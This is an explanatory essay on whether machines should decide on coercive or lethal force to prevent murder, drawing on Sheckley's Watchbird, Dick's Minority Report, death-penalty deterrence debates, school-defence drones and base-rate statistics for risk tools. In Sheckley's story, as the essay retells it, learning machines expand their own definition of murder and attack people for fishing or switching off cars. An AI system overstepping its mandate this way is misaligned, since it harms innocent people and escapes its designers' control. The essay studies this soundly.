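# Should a machine be allowed to decide on force or killing in order to prevent murder?

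## What does it mean to let a machine decide about violence?

Police forces, prisons and armies already use machines to help choose whom to watch, confine or attack. People disagree, in ethics and in law, about whether a machine should go further and stop or kill people to prevent murder. Opponents argue that humans should make the judgements about hurting or killing someone, and that handing them to a machine weakens human responsibility. Supporters argue that if the machine would save many lives, this concern is too small to justify the deaths that would result from not using it.

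Robert Sheckley's story *Watchbird* (*Galaxy Science Fiction*, 1953) contains an early, compact version of the argument. American firms build flying machines, called watchbirds, that detect the brain waves and gland secretions of a person about to kill and stun him with an electric shock. A government official tells the manufacturers that every city and town will get them. One manufacturer, Gelsen, sees a "moral danger in allowing a machine to make decisions that are rightfully Man's." Another replies that the watchbird will only reinforce what honest men have always decided. The official is more sympathetic. He finds it sad that a machine must enforce the law, but he knows of no other way to stop a murderer before he strikes. He thinks it would be unfair to the many innocent people killed every year to hold the machine back on philosophical grounds, and Gelsen unhappily agrees.

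Gelsen fully supports a machine to stop murder and objects only to its learning circuits. These let the watchbirds revise what they look for, and later lead them to count fishing and switching off a car as murder. By Gelsen's own earlier testimony, the machines would stop about 70 percent of murders without those circuits. In a country with 10,000 murders a year, both men would therefore accept a machine that stops 7,000, and they disagree about whether to add learning circuits to try to prevent the other 3,000. So a person can let a machine do much of the work and still want to limit what it decides. Choosing that limit requires breaking the decision into its parts.

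### The steps of a decision about force

In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) hold that machines only "execute processes" and never make decisions in a sense that matters to philosophy or law. Gelsen's chief engineer similarly tells him that a watchbird has no more volition than a thermometer. Even if they are right, a watchbird can stun a man whose case no human has considered, and that is what people argue about. Here, a *machine decision* is one in which a machine's output determines what happens to a person, with no human judging that case. A *coercive decision*, whether made by a human or a machine, is a decision to stop, search, restrain, detain or hurt a person against their will, short of killing.

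Any decision to use force on someone involves four steps:

- detecting a threat, such as a drawn gun or a worrying pattern in police records;
- judging the person, which means concluding that this individual is the source of the danger and is not, say, an actor or a police officer;
- authorising force, which includes settling how much;
- applying it.

The list adapts an older one from the study of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) summarises its four functions as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, from 1, where the human makes every decision, to 10, where the computer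 does.

A watchbird does all four steps itself, while real weapons automate some and leave others to people. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) contrasts a Samsung sentry gun, which finds its target with motion detectors but does not trigger itself, with precision-guided munitions, which steer themselves towards a target they did not select and then trigger themselves.

It matters which step goes to the machine. Lundgren and Wood think it much less fraught for a machine to track a target that a human has already identified than for a machine to find the target and pass the tracking to a human. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) reports that machine help with gathering and analysing information can improve on unaided human performance even when it is only 70 percent reliable, whereas the value of automating the choice or the action depends more on whether people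 trust the machine to the right degree. This does not seem enough to show that the early steps are safe to hand over when the decision is about violence. If a sensor reports a gun where there is a telephone, the officer who authorises force relies on that report and can make the wrong decision despite judging carefully.

### Advising, acting unless stopped, acting alone

Machines also differ in what happens when the human does nothing. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons this way, using terms that are still current. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon delivers force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it acts on its own, but an operator supervises and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects targets and delivers force without human input. The same distinction applies to machines without weapons. If a police officer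 doesn't respond, a program that only advises the officer takes no action against the suspect, while one designed to act unless somebody objects goes ahead.

The middle category, supervised weapons, is the hardest to classify. Human Rights Watch counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to make a real difference. The US Department of Defense definition, which Lundgren and Wood take as standard, covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator can override count, and so do landmines and missile interceptors, so by this definition autonomous weapons have existed for decades. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, and called automatic defences against incoming munitions precursors to them. Much of the disagreement is about what "autonomous"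 means. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no universally accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon, and notes that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, accepts that the loop vocabulary is appealing but considers it a simplification.

The watchbirds act alone, with no central control, and engineers see them once a week for a repair check. When the government later needs machines to hunt the watchbirds down, it leaves out remote control because that would be too slow. Speed is a serious reason for removing the human from the decision, but only in some cases of preventing murder.

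### An attack under way and a forecast

In the watchbird's first rescue, a frightened thief named Dinelli is pointing a gun at a grocer and has begun to fire when a shock knocks him down. In another, a hired killer named Greco takes aim at a stranger. Greco feels nothing in particular, so he gives off none of the usual signs, but a watchbird identifies him by extrapolating from what other watchbirds have learned. It knocks him down twice, but he keeps trying to aim, and the next shock kills him. In both scenes, a bystander could have seen that the attack had started.

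In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* (1956), an agency called Precrime keeps three mutants who babble about the future. Machines turn the babble into punched cards bearing the names of future offenders. Staff choose which names to pursue, and the police put those people in a detention camp about a week before the crime would have happened. The agency's founder, Anderton, is proud that felonies have fallen by 99.8 percent and that there has been only one murder in five years. He also concedes that imprisoning people who have broken no law is a "basic legalistic drawback". Criminologists have since adopted Dick's term, using *pre-crime* to mean action by the state against a person for an offence they are expected to commit but have not begun.

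Stopping Dinelli is not pre-crime. Stopping Greco a minute earlier, when he is leaning on a wall with his hand on a pistol in his pocket, is harder to classify, as some cases always will be. But clear cases of the two kinds differ in ways that matter to whether a machine should decide on force.

One question is whether anyone can check the result. The grocer can say what Dinelli was doing. When Precrime arrests someone and no murder follows, the agency counts a success, but no murder would have followed a false forecast either. Anderton says the crime itself becomes "absolute metaphysics". He faces the same problem as the accused when a card names him as the future killer of a man he has never heard of.

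The two cases also differ in how much time they leave for review. A watchbird has perhaps a second before Dinelli fires, which is too short for any official to review the case. Precrime's forecasts reach one or two weeks ahead, which is long enough for a person to look into each one. The argument from speed therefore supports letting a machine act alone mainly where an attack is already visible, and gives almost no support to letting it act alone on a forecast.

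Having the time does not guarantee that people use it well. Precrime has a human in the loop, since people choose whom it arrests. But Anderton hands the cards to a subordinate with instructions to pick out the ones they want, which mostly means setting aside thefts and tax evasion. He sorts the crimes by seriousness and relies on the forecast for whether the person named on the card would really have committed the crime.

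### Two ways of judging the bargain

The Los Angeles Times review of Dick's story, *High-Concept Sci-Fi Short Story’s a Bit Short on Details*, found something alarming in detaining people before they do anything wrong, but allowed that this might be a small harm compared with saving countless innocent victims.

Weighing the deaths a machine causes against the deaths it prevents is roughly utilitarian reasoning. *Utilitarianism* is the view that the right act or policy is the one with the best total consequences for everyone's welfare. Suppose a machine prevents 100 murders in a year and kills five people by mistake. A utilitarian starts with a net 95 lives saved, subtracts the machine's other harms (fear, abuse by officials, injuries to people it stops wrongly), and compares the result with that of the next best policy. To a utilitarian, it makes no difference in itself that murderers would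 have killed the 100 and the state killed the five.

*Deontology* is the view that some acts wrong a person even when they produce the best total outcome. A deontologist would object that the state killed the five, who had done nothing, and that saving twenty times as many strangers with the same machine may not justify this to them. Some would go further and say that killing even a guilty man wrongs him if no person has judged his case. Gelsen seems to have something like this in mind when he says that certain decisions are "rightfully" human, though he later admits that he is unsure what he means.

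A utilitarian or a deontologist could take either side. The official in *Watchbird* argues from lives saved, but he also says that holding back would be *unfair* to the victims, and a deontologist who thinks the state owes its citizens protection could say the same. A utilitarian could side with Gelsen if she expected the machine to go badly wrong. Stopping murders is also a narrower aim than the utilitarian's, which is to promote welfare. Sheckley's machines let people starve because starvation comes from an omission and their orders cover only acts. The two theories differ in how they treat evidence. Better figures on lives saved and mistakes made ought to affect a utilitarian's view, but they may not affect the view of someone who thinks that even a machine that made no errors would be doing what only people may do.

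### Four senses of responsibility

The claim that machines erode responsibility is hard to assess without knowing which kind of responsibility is meant. Suppose a machine mistakes a man for a killer and shocks him, and he dies. The machine *caused* the death, as a storm or a failed brake can cause one. *Blame* requires a person who knew of the risk, or should have known, and could have acted otherwise. The police chief who put the machine on the street may *owe an answer* to the family about what happened and why, even if she did nothing wrong. And somebody may *owe compensation*, which the law can require of a manufacturer or a government without finding anyone at fault.

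When the watchbirds go wrong, the head of one firm announces that the government must accept the responsibility, "both moral and financial". Gelsen separates the two, sending his several dozen lawsuits to the government while still holding himself responsible for the disaster. *Losing Humanity* raised the worry that there might be no one to blame for harm done by autonomous weapons, since the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each have a fair defence, and there is no point in punishing the robot. Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be blamed. A public fund would compensate the victims, but there would still be no one who could fairly be blamed.

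Holding back also carries responsibility. Anderton says that if his agency lets one criminal through, it is "solely responsible" for the death. Someone who refuses to deploy a working machine may likewise be answerable to the families of the people it would have saved.

### The two real settings

Nobody has built a watchbird. The real machines that come closest fall into two groups.

The first consists of programs that score how likely a person is to offend. Britain's Ministry of Justice has worked on what it first called a homicide prediction project, according to Engadget's *UK is going full Minority Report with ‘murder prediction’ research*. The campaign group Statewatch, which uncovered the project, says it drew on police data about 100,000 to 500,000 people; the ministry says it is for research only. British police are considering nearly a hundred AI projects, and one idea is to aim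 predictive tools at 1,000 men who have been punished for sexual crimes against women and girls and have a high risk of reoffending, according to Observador's *Polícia britânica prepara versão de "Minority Report" com introdução de IA* (2026). Exame's *Polícia do Reino Unido desenvolve ferramenta de IA para prever crimes* (2026) reports that internal audits of a British police system found some of its results unreliable.

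Judges and prisons in the United States also consult scores. Heute's *KI soll Gewalt im Gefängnis vorhersagen* reports that Michigan plans to begin a pilot in several men's prisons in December 2026. Under the plan, software would forecast which inmates are dangerous, and the forecast would determine which of five security levels they go to. If staff adopt the level without looking at the prisoner's case, the machine has made the decision, even though it uses no physical force.

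The second group is armed machines. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that weapons that can identify, select and engage targets, with varying degrees of human oversight, have raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects such weapons to be used in law enforcement as well as in war.

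Advocates and critics both tend to use evidence about one group to argue about the other, but such evidence does not automatically apply. Even within military uses, Lundgren and Wood cite the view that each combination of domain, function and level has its own "profile of control, error, reversibility, and moral risk". Prison and battlefield uses differ even more. A risk score predicts what someone will do over months or years, and researchers test it against later records of arrest or conviction. A missile interceptor responds within seconds to an object with a distinctive signature. Lundgren and Wood note that machines are generally more reliable at identifying vehicles and equipment than at telling whether a human being is a combatant, so a good record against missiles is little evidence that a machine could recognise a murderer in a shop. A prison can also move a man out of the wrong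 security level, if belatedly, whereas a weapon that kills the wrong man has made a mistake that cannot be undone. Findings about how people supervise machines may transfer better, but only where the supervisors have similar information and similar time to use it.

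## What is the argument that preventing murders comes first?

Sheckley's official thought that philosophical doubts about the watchbirds could not justify the murders that would go on without them. Written out in full, a utilitarian's version of his argument has five premises:

1. A violent death is a very great loss, and equally great whether a murderer, a police officer or a machine causes it.
2. A state that could prevent a killing and does not is answerable for it.
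3. Some machines would prevent killings that people, with the other means they have, would not.
4. The harm these machines do, including to people they stop by mistake, is smaller than the harm they prevent.
5. Nothing else about a machine decision, such as the fact that no human judged the case, is bad enough to make up the difference.

So the state ought to let such machines act.

Whether a machine saves lives on balance (premises 3 and 4) is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one machine to another. Gelsen would probably reject premise 5. A utilitarian already accepts premise 2, since she judges a policy only by its results, but other people need persuading. Most of them think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull him out. If that holds for governments too, a state can decline to use the machine on the grounds that the murderers did the killing.

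### Can a government merely stand by?

The fullest legal argument that preventing murders comes first is about the death penalty. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) start from a statistical study of 3,054 American counties, which found that each execution prevented eighteen murders on average. The two law professors do not vouch for the figure, but they ask opponents of the death penalty to suppose it is right and explain why the state should still refuse to execute anyone.

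They imagine a government choosing between two packages of policies against murder. Package A contains prison terms, life sentences and programmes to keep released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. If B would lead to fewer deaths, a government that picks A, or leaves it in place, has chosen the policy with more murders. It cannot call this doing nothing, because some policy on murder will be in force whatever it does.

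Sunstein and Vermeule also give reasons for judging private people more leniently when they fail to help than when they do harm. Harming others shows a worse character than failing to step in. A general duty to assist strangers would greatly restrict people's liberty. Courts would struggle to judge everyone's failures to help, especially as a person who neglects one stranger may be busy looking after someone else. These reasons do little to excuse officials who fail to act. An official loses no liberty when citizens ask her to act against domestic violence, since protecting them is her job.

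Much of the article is aimed at deontologists, few of whom now hold that killing is wrong whatever the stakes. Most allow an exception when enough lives depend on it, and Sunstein and Vermeule think most would start to do so at roughly eighteen lives saved for one taken. They point out that police may already kill a hostage-taker to save the hostages. Critics of executions usually object that they can't be reversed and that they sometimes kill the wrong person or fall more heavily on one race. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that all of this is true of murder as well. In 2003, for example, 48 percent of American murder victims were black.

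The argument extends easily to machines. A city that owns a working watchbird and keeps it in a warehouse has chosen package A. But Sunstein and Vermeule can say that the great majority of the people a state executes are guilty, because courts have convicted them, whereas no court has convicted the people a machine stops. A gunman who is already firing resembles the hostage-taker, but a man with a high score from a program that predicts offending (a *risk assessment tool*) resembles neither the hostage-taker nor the convict.

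Carol Steiker, a Harvard law professor who opposes the death penalty, replied in the same December 2005 issue of the *Stanford Law Review* with *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (Steiker, 2005). She grants that governments have special duties but denies that this makes an execution morally equivalent to a murder the state failed to deter. The state kills a convict on purpose. When it fails to deter a murder, it may be reckless, and it may even know that more people will die, but it is not aiming at anyone's death. This difference in purpose can matter morally even if the difference between acts and omissions does not.

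An execution is also a punishment, and Steiker argues that punishments can be unjust for reasons unrelated to the general wrongness of killing, such as being out of proportion to the crime or denying the offender's dignity. She thinks that if only the number of deaths counts, it is hard to explain why a state should not also hurt an offender's innocent relatives, or execute drunk drivers, when that would save enough people. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply, similarly argues that the same reasoning would justify other injustices by the state as well as executions.

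Sunstein and Vermeule had anticipated something like this. They answer that a state that framed innocent people to frighten murderers would weaken the deterrent, because punishment would no longer depend on guilt. The state would also have to keep the policy secret, and would probably fail. This reply is reasonable, but the protection of the innocent then rests on facts about deterrence and secrecy, and Steiker wants a firmer basis for it.

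How much of her reply applies depends on what the machine does. It hardly applies to a shock that stops the thief Dinelli from shooting a grocer, because the shock is not a punishment and the state that authorised it was not trying to kill him. Her point about purpose does apply to a machine built to kill. Her point about punishment probably applies to locking a man up for a crime he has not begun, since that looks a lot like punishment whatever the authorities call it.

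### What happened to the eighteen lives

The statistics held up less well than the moral argument. Donohue and Wolfers (2005), in *Uses and Abuses of Empirical Evidence in the Death Penalty Debate*, reran the main analyses with different samples, control variables and comparison groups, and found that small changes gave very different results. American states execute so few people that nobody can reliably separate the effect of executions from ordinary yearly swings in the homicide rate. Donohue and Wolfers were unsure even whether executions reduce or increase murders. Nyhan (2006), in *Death penalty deterrence*, reports that when they applied standard corrections to the most prominent study, which had estimated that each execution saves eighteen lives, the plausible range for a single execution ran from 119 lives saved to 82 lives lost.

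The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of this research and found it "not informative" about whether the death penalty raises, lowers or does not affect the number of murders. None of the studies accounted for the severity of other punishments for murder, such as life without parole, although the question is how much more the death penalty deters. The studies also lacked a good account of what would-be murderers believe about their chances of execution. Many assumed that murderers respond to the real risk, which is hard even for a researcher to calculate, because states had executed only 15 percent of people sentenced to death since 1976. The committee advised policymakers not to rely on the studies. It added that a lack of evidence does not show that there is no effect.

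Sunstein and Vermeule argued that reasonable doubt should not rule out a policy with a significant chance of saving many lives. That is sensible when the worst likely outcome is that the policy does nothing. The argument is much less useful when the policy may also cause deaths, and the range from 119 lives saved to 82 lost includes that possibility.

None of this refutes premise 2, which is a moral claim. It is mainly a reason for caution about premise 3, especially where nobody can check whether a murder would have happened, as with Precrime's arrests. Supporters of a machine meant to deter murderers, or to confine people who would have killed, face the same difficulty as the death-penalty researchers.

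### A rule for when to act

The utilitarian argument becomes a rule once the gains and losses have numbers. Act when

**p × e × n × V > c + s**

where

- *p* is the chance that the person would kill;
- *e* is the chance that the action prevents it;
- *n* is the expected number of victims if he does kill;
- *V* is the loss in one death;
- *c* is the harm to the person stopped;
- *s* is the cost to everyone else.

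The left side is the loss that the action can be expected to avert, and the right side is what the action costs.

Let V = 1, so that every other harm is measured as a fraction of a death. Suppose the action works nine times in ten (e = 0.9) and harms nobody else (s = 0). The values of c in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the rule behaves.

| Action | Harm to the person (c) | Expected victims (n) | Act if p is above |
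|---|---|---|---|
| Stun | 0.001 | 1 | about 0.1% |
| Detain | 0.1 | 1 | about 11% |
| Kill | 1 | 1 | never |
| Kill | 1 | 10 | about 11% |

Each threshold is c / (e × n × V). For detention this is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. For killing with one expected victim it is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11, which cannot be met because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The thresholds seem harder to accept when expressed as numbers of people. If p is at the threshold for a stun, the machine shocks about 900 people for each one who would have killed. A utilitarian can accept that, provided a shock really is only a thousandth as bad as a death. At the threshold for detention, the state locks up nine people, eight of whom would have killed nobody. At the threshold for killing with ten expected victims, the state kills nine people, eight of whom would have killed nobody, and saves nine lives on average.

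So the argument supports mild coercion far more easily than lethal force. On these values, killing does a thousand times the harm of a stun, so it requires proportionally better evidence unless a great many lives are at stake. A utilitarian also has to compare killing with the state's other options. If an attacker is otherwise certain to kill ten people, stunning him with 90 percent reliability is worth almost nine lives. Killing him is worth more only if it is about ten percentage points more likely to work. The argument therefore supports lethal force only when many people are in danger and nothing milder is nearly as reliable.

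The result for one victim is strange, though. Most people think an officer may shoot a man who is about to stab someone if that is the only way to stop him. The rule forbids this because it counts the attacker's life the same as the victim's. A utilitarian can reply that a man who kills once may kill again, which raises n. Others would say the attacker has lost some of his claim not to be hurt, but that argument goes beyond adding up welfare.

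Setting s to zero favours the case for the machine, especially for the mildest actions. Suppose that each use of the machine also does the public harm equivalent to a hundredth of a death, through fear and expense. The threshold for a stun then rises from about 0.1 percent to 1.2 percent, while the threshold for detention rises only from 11 to 12 percent and the threshold for killing to save ten people hardly changes. Mild coercion is the easiest kind to defend, but the defence depends heavily on how it affects everybody who is not stopped.

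e should include only the prevention that the machine adds. If a guard would have prevented the killing half the time anyway, the machine's e is 0.4 rather than 0.9. This applies the National Research Council's point about life sentences to a single rescue. All of the examples also assume that somebody knows p, which is doubtful for a forecast.

### Frightened soldiers

A different argument for machines starts from how badly people use force. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that armed robots could follow the laws of war better than the human soldiers they would replace, and that fewer civilians would die as a result. He does not claim that the robots would be perfect.

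Part of his evidence is a US Army survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq in 2006. About a tenth said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when there was no need. Fewer than half agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

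Arkin thinks a robot could do better than a human soldier. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target, whereas a soldier may shoot first for fear of dying. It does not feel anger or seek revenge for dead friends. People under stress tend to see what they expect and disregard evidence against it, and he thinks engineers could build robots without that weakness. A robot might also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and record abuses by the troops beside it. Arkin has designed software meant to keep a robot within the laws of war.

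The survey is evidence about soldiers, not robots. Arkin accepts that no robot yet meets his standard, and he has supported a moratorium on using such weapons until one does. But the comparison he asks for seems right. A utilitarian should compare a machine's mistakes with those people make in the same job, as Jon Kleinberg and colleagues did with judges' bail decisions in New York.

His best point, about self-protection, is weaker when the aim is to stop a murder. A robot on patrol that waits to see whether a man is armed risks only itself, but if the man is pointing a gun at a grocer, waiting puts the grocer at risk. The point also doesn't really depend on autonomy, because a human pilot steering a drone from another city is in no danger either and can be patient without handing the decision to a machine. Autonomy adds freedom from the pilot's anger or panic, and perhaps speed.

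### What a utilitarian should worry about

Someone who accepts the whole argument so far can still oppose the machines, because some of their drawbacks are not apparent from a single rescue.

One risk is misuse. A government that can stun anyone about to commit murder could change the settings to stun people about to join a protest, and it would need fewer willing police officers than governments have needed in the past. Such an abuse may be unlikely in a given year, but the harm could be so large that it outweighs everything else in the calculation.

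Public fear is another harm to count. Sunstein and Vermeule cite John Rawls's point that a policy of convicting innocent people would leave all other innocent people uncertain about their own safety, and that this uncertainty counts against the policy. People who know that a machine may shock them for a sudden movement would feel a milder form of it, even if the machine never does.

An officer who mistakes telephones for guns endangers the people on his beat, but a fault in a program affects every machine that runs it. Suppose a country has 10,000 machines and a fault makes each of them stun one harmless person a week. That comes to 520,000 stuns a year. If each stun counts as 0.001 of a death, the total harm is as bad as 520 deaths. But engineers who find the fault can correct every machine at once, which nobody can do with police officers.

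Worries like these lead many utilitarians to apply the theory to rules rather than single acts. A *rule-utilitarian* asks which rule would have the best consequences if people adopted it, and then follows that rule even when breaking it looks better in a particular case. Suppose officials may kill a man whenever they estimate a 12 percent chance that he will murder ten people. The formula allows this. But if the true chance in such cases is 3 percent, they will save about 27 people for every 100 they kill. A flat ban on killing people because of a forecast would lose a few lives in the rare cases where the forecast was good, but it would save more in the others.

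Sunstein and Vermeule accept reasoning of this kind. They allow that a ban on torture might be justified if torture brings little benefit, officials are likely to abuse it, and the people on the front line cannot tell the good cases from the bad. They defend the standard of proof in criminal trials in the same way, arguing that convicting the innocent does more harm overall than acquitting the guilty.

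The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that rule-utilitarianism is a kind of "rule worship", since it tells people to keep a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good. The usual reply is that officials rarely know this and often think they do. A supporter of machines can build on Smart's objection. If the reason for a ban is that frightened or biased people cannot tell which cases justify force, and a machine could be shown to do this well, that reason becomes weaker. It still has some weight, because people would choose the machine's targets and thresholds and could misuse that power. A rule-utilitarian might reasonably let machines stun someone whose attack is already visible, but forbid them to kill and forbid anyone to use force on a forecast alone.

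### Drones in schools

In May 2022 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Police waited 77 minutes before moving in and killing him. Nine days later Axon, which makes Tasers, announced that it would develop Taser-armed drones for schools. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that a drone already in the building could disable a gunman within about a minute, long before police usually can, and without killing him. This is close to an ideal case under the decision rule because the attack is under way (so p is near 1), there are many potential victims, and the harm to the attacker is small. Smith also said that a human would decide when to fire and would be responsible for the decision.

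A few weeks earlier, Axon's ethics board of outside experts had voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of Taser drones. Smith announced the school drones anyway. The board objected publicly, and Axon paused the project, but nine members resigned the next day. They said that the system would require constant surveillance of schoolchildren, had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and would distract from better remedies. A utilitarian could make every one of these objections, because they amount to claims that e is low and s is high.

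Another company, Campus Guardian Angel of Austin, Texas, has since gone ahead with a similar idea, without the Tasers. It keeps drones in boxes inside schools. Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026) describes them as the size of a large frisbee, with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. If those fail, a drone can fly into the attacker at 60 to 70 miles an hour, and the impact would presumably do more harm than a thousandth of a death.

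People make the decisions. According to Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, someone at the school who sees a weapon presses a panic button, and a team in Austin takes over. One member tracks the person with the gun, another chooses the best camera views, and pilots fly the drones alongside a tactical commander, who usually has hostage-rescue experience. A company official told Geo News, in *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), that if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, the operators will first use the drone's radio to try to talk him into putting it down, but if he is shooting, they will ram or spray him immediately. Bill King of Campus Guardian Angel says that artificial intelligence does not operate the drones, and that people find this reassuring.

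The rollout has been slow. Hartman's *Photos* (2026) reported in March that the company expected to have its system working in three Florida schools by the end of that month. In May its chief executive, Justin Marston, promised the system for August at Deltona High School, which was to have 39 drones. The Florida legislature had provided $557,000 for three districts. By late July at least nine American schools were getting the drones, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Some schools installing pepper-spraying drones to help stop active school shooters* (2026). In mid-October Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) described Deltona High as the first school to try them.

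Marston says that most mass shootings are over within two minutes. His company aims to respond in five seconds, reach the gunman in fifteen and incapacitate him within sixty. It has demonstrated these targets in drills with actors and dummies. If it can meet them in a real attack, a human may have enough time to decide even after the attack has begun, which would weaken the argument that a machine should act alone because humans are too slow.

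Nobody knows yet whether the drones work. Geo News reported in May that they had not faced a real attacker. Kenneth Trump, a school-security consultant, told Straight Arrow News that there were too many variables and a high risk of unintended consequences. The trials are unlikely to show soon whether the drones can stop a shooting. Geo News cites a count of 233 incidents involving firearms at American schools in 2025. There are more than 100,000 schools in the country, so at that rate nine average schools would together have about one such incident every fifty years, and many of those incidents would not be mass shootings.

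King says the best outcome would be to put the drones in every American school and never use them, because they would deter attackers. The company would then have no rescues to cite and would have to show deterrence statistically, which studies of the death penalty failed to do. Hartman says the drones cost about $8 per student a month, which comes to nearly $5 billion a year for the roughly 50 million children in American public schools. A utilitarian would ask how many lives that money could save in other ways.

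## How well can anyone predict who will kill?

A rule that weighs lives saved against harm done requires an estimate of *p*, the chance that a particular person would kill. Witnesses can provide the evidence for it if a man is already shooting, but before anything has happened, the estimate has to come from statistics about people with similar records. Murder is so rare that even an excellent forecast would be wrong about most of the people it identified as future murderers.

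### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The *base rate* of an offence is the share of a group who will commit it. A tool's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely it is to flag a future offender than someone who will not offend. If it flags 40 percent of future offenders and 10 percent of everyone else, its likelihood ratio is 4. Its *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who would have offended. A judge deciding whether to jail someone because of a flag mainly needs to know the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate as well as the tool.

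Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out the connection for the tools that advise American judges on whom to hold before trial. Let π be the base rate, *s* the share of future offenders the tool flags, and *q* the share of everyone else it flags. Correctly flagged people then make up *s*π of the whole group, and wrongly flagged people make up *q*(1 − π). Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the positive predictive value (PPV):

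**PPV = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))**

Divide the top and bottom by *q*(1 − π), and write LR for the likelihood ratio *s*/*q* and Ω for the odds π/(1 − π). The result is

**PPV = (LR × Ω) / (1 + LR × Ω)**

In other words, a flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 3 percent the odds of offending are 3 to 97, or about 1 to 32, so a flag has to multiply them by 32 before offending becomes as likely as not. For a flag to be right with probability α or better, the tool needs

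**LR ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − π)/π**

The table gives some of the values Pollanen calculates.

| Base rate | LR needed to be right 1 time in 4 | LR needed to be right half the time | LR needed to be right 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

In most American jurisdictions, police arrest 2 to 5 percent of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. A flag for violence would therefore need a likelihood ratio of 19 to 49 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach about 2 to 6.

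His most direct evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose scores for 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, are public. It flagged 39.6 percent of those who went on to reoffend violently and 9.2 percent of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Of the defendants it flagged, 47 percent reoffended violently, but the share was that high only because the data defined violence broadly, which put the rate among all defendants at 17.3 percent. If that rate were 3 percent, the same likelihood ratio would mean that 12 percent of those flagged reoffended violently.

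For other tools he mostly has to use a different statistic, the AUC, which is the chance that a tool scores a randomly chosen offender above a randomly chosen non-offender. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A review of 19 instruments found a median of 0.68 for violence. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the offence is, so a tool can have a respectable AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags when the offence is rare. An AUC can be converted only roughly into a likelihood ratio, which also depends on where officials set the cutoff. A very high cutoff can make flags much more reliable, but the tool then misses most future offenders.

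Being right half the time is only a benchmark. American federal law requires "clear and convincing evidence" of danger before a judge can detain someone as dangerous, and federal judges in one survey equated that standard with a probability of about 75 percent. A utilitarian might accept a much lower probability. With a likelihood ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3 percent, a flag is right 11 percent of the time. This happens to match the detention threshold in the earlier worked example of the decision rule, but that threshold was for preventing a death, and most violent felonies do not kill anyone.

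### Finding 250 killers among half a million people

Murders are much rarer than violent felonies. Suppose a database covers 500,000 people, of whom 250 will kill, so the base rate is 0.05 percent. Suppose also that the state has a tool that flags 80 percent of the future killers and 1 percent of everyone else, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 80.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
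| Will kill | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| Will not kill | about 5,000 | about 494,750 | 499,750 |

The tool flags about 5,200 people, and 200 of them, or 3.8 percent, are future killers. Only one person in 2,000 is a future killer, so for half its flags to be right, the tool would have to flag future killers at about 2,000 times the rate it flags other people, a likelihood ratio of 2,000. If it still caught 80 percent of the killers, it could flag only one in 2,500 of the others. With a likelihood ratio of 4, about one flag in 500 would be right.

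A prediction can still be useful when only 3.8 percent of the people it flags would go on to kill. That is 77 times the base rate, and if the state offered each flagged person a social worker or treatment for drinking, it would reach four-fifths of the future killers. If it instead locked up all 5,200, it would imprison about 5,000 people who were never going to kill anyone.

This is a problem for the utilitarian case, which is strongest for mild coercion such as a stun. Stunning a man because he is forecast to kill would not prevent the murder, since there is no attack to interrupt. To prevent it by force, the state would have to restrain or confine him for the whole period the forecast covers, which does far more harm than stunning him.

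### Why rescaling does not help, and heavier policing hurts

Engineers often recalibrate a disappointing tool, adjusting its scores to match what happens. If 11 percent of the people with a score of 8 go on to offend, the tool can report "11 percent" instead of "8". The percentage represents the risk more accurately, and a judge may be less impressed by it. But Pollanen proves that recalibration cannot change the likelihood ratio. Any adjustment that keeps people in the same order leaves the same people above the corresponding cutoff, so the tool flags exactly the same offenders and non-offenders as before, and doing better requires new information about the people being scored.

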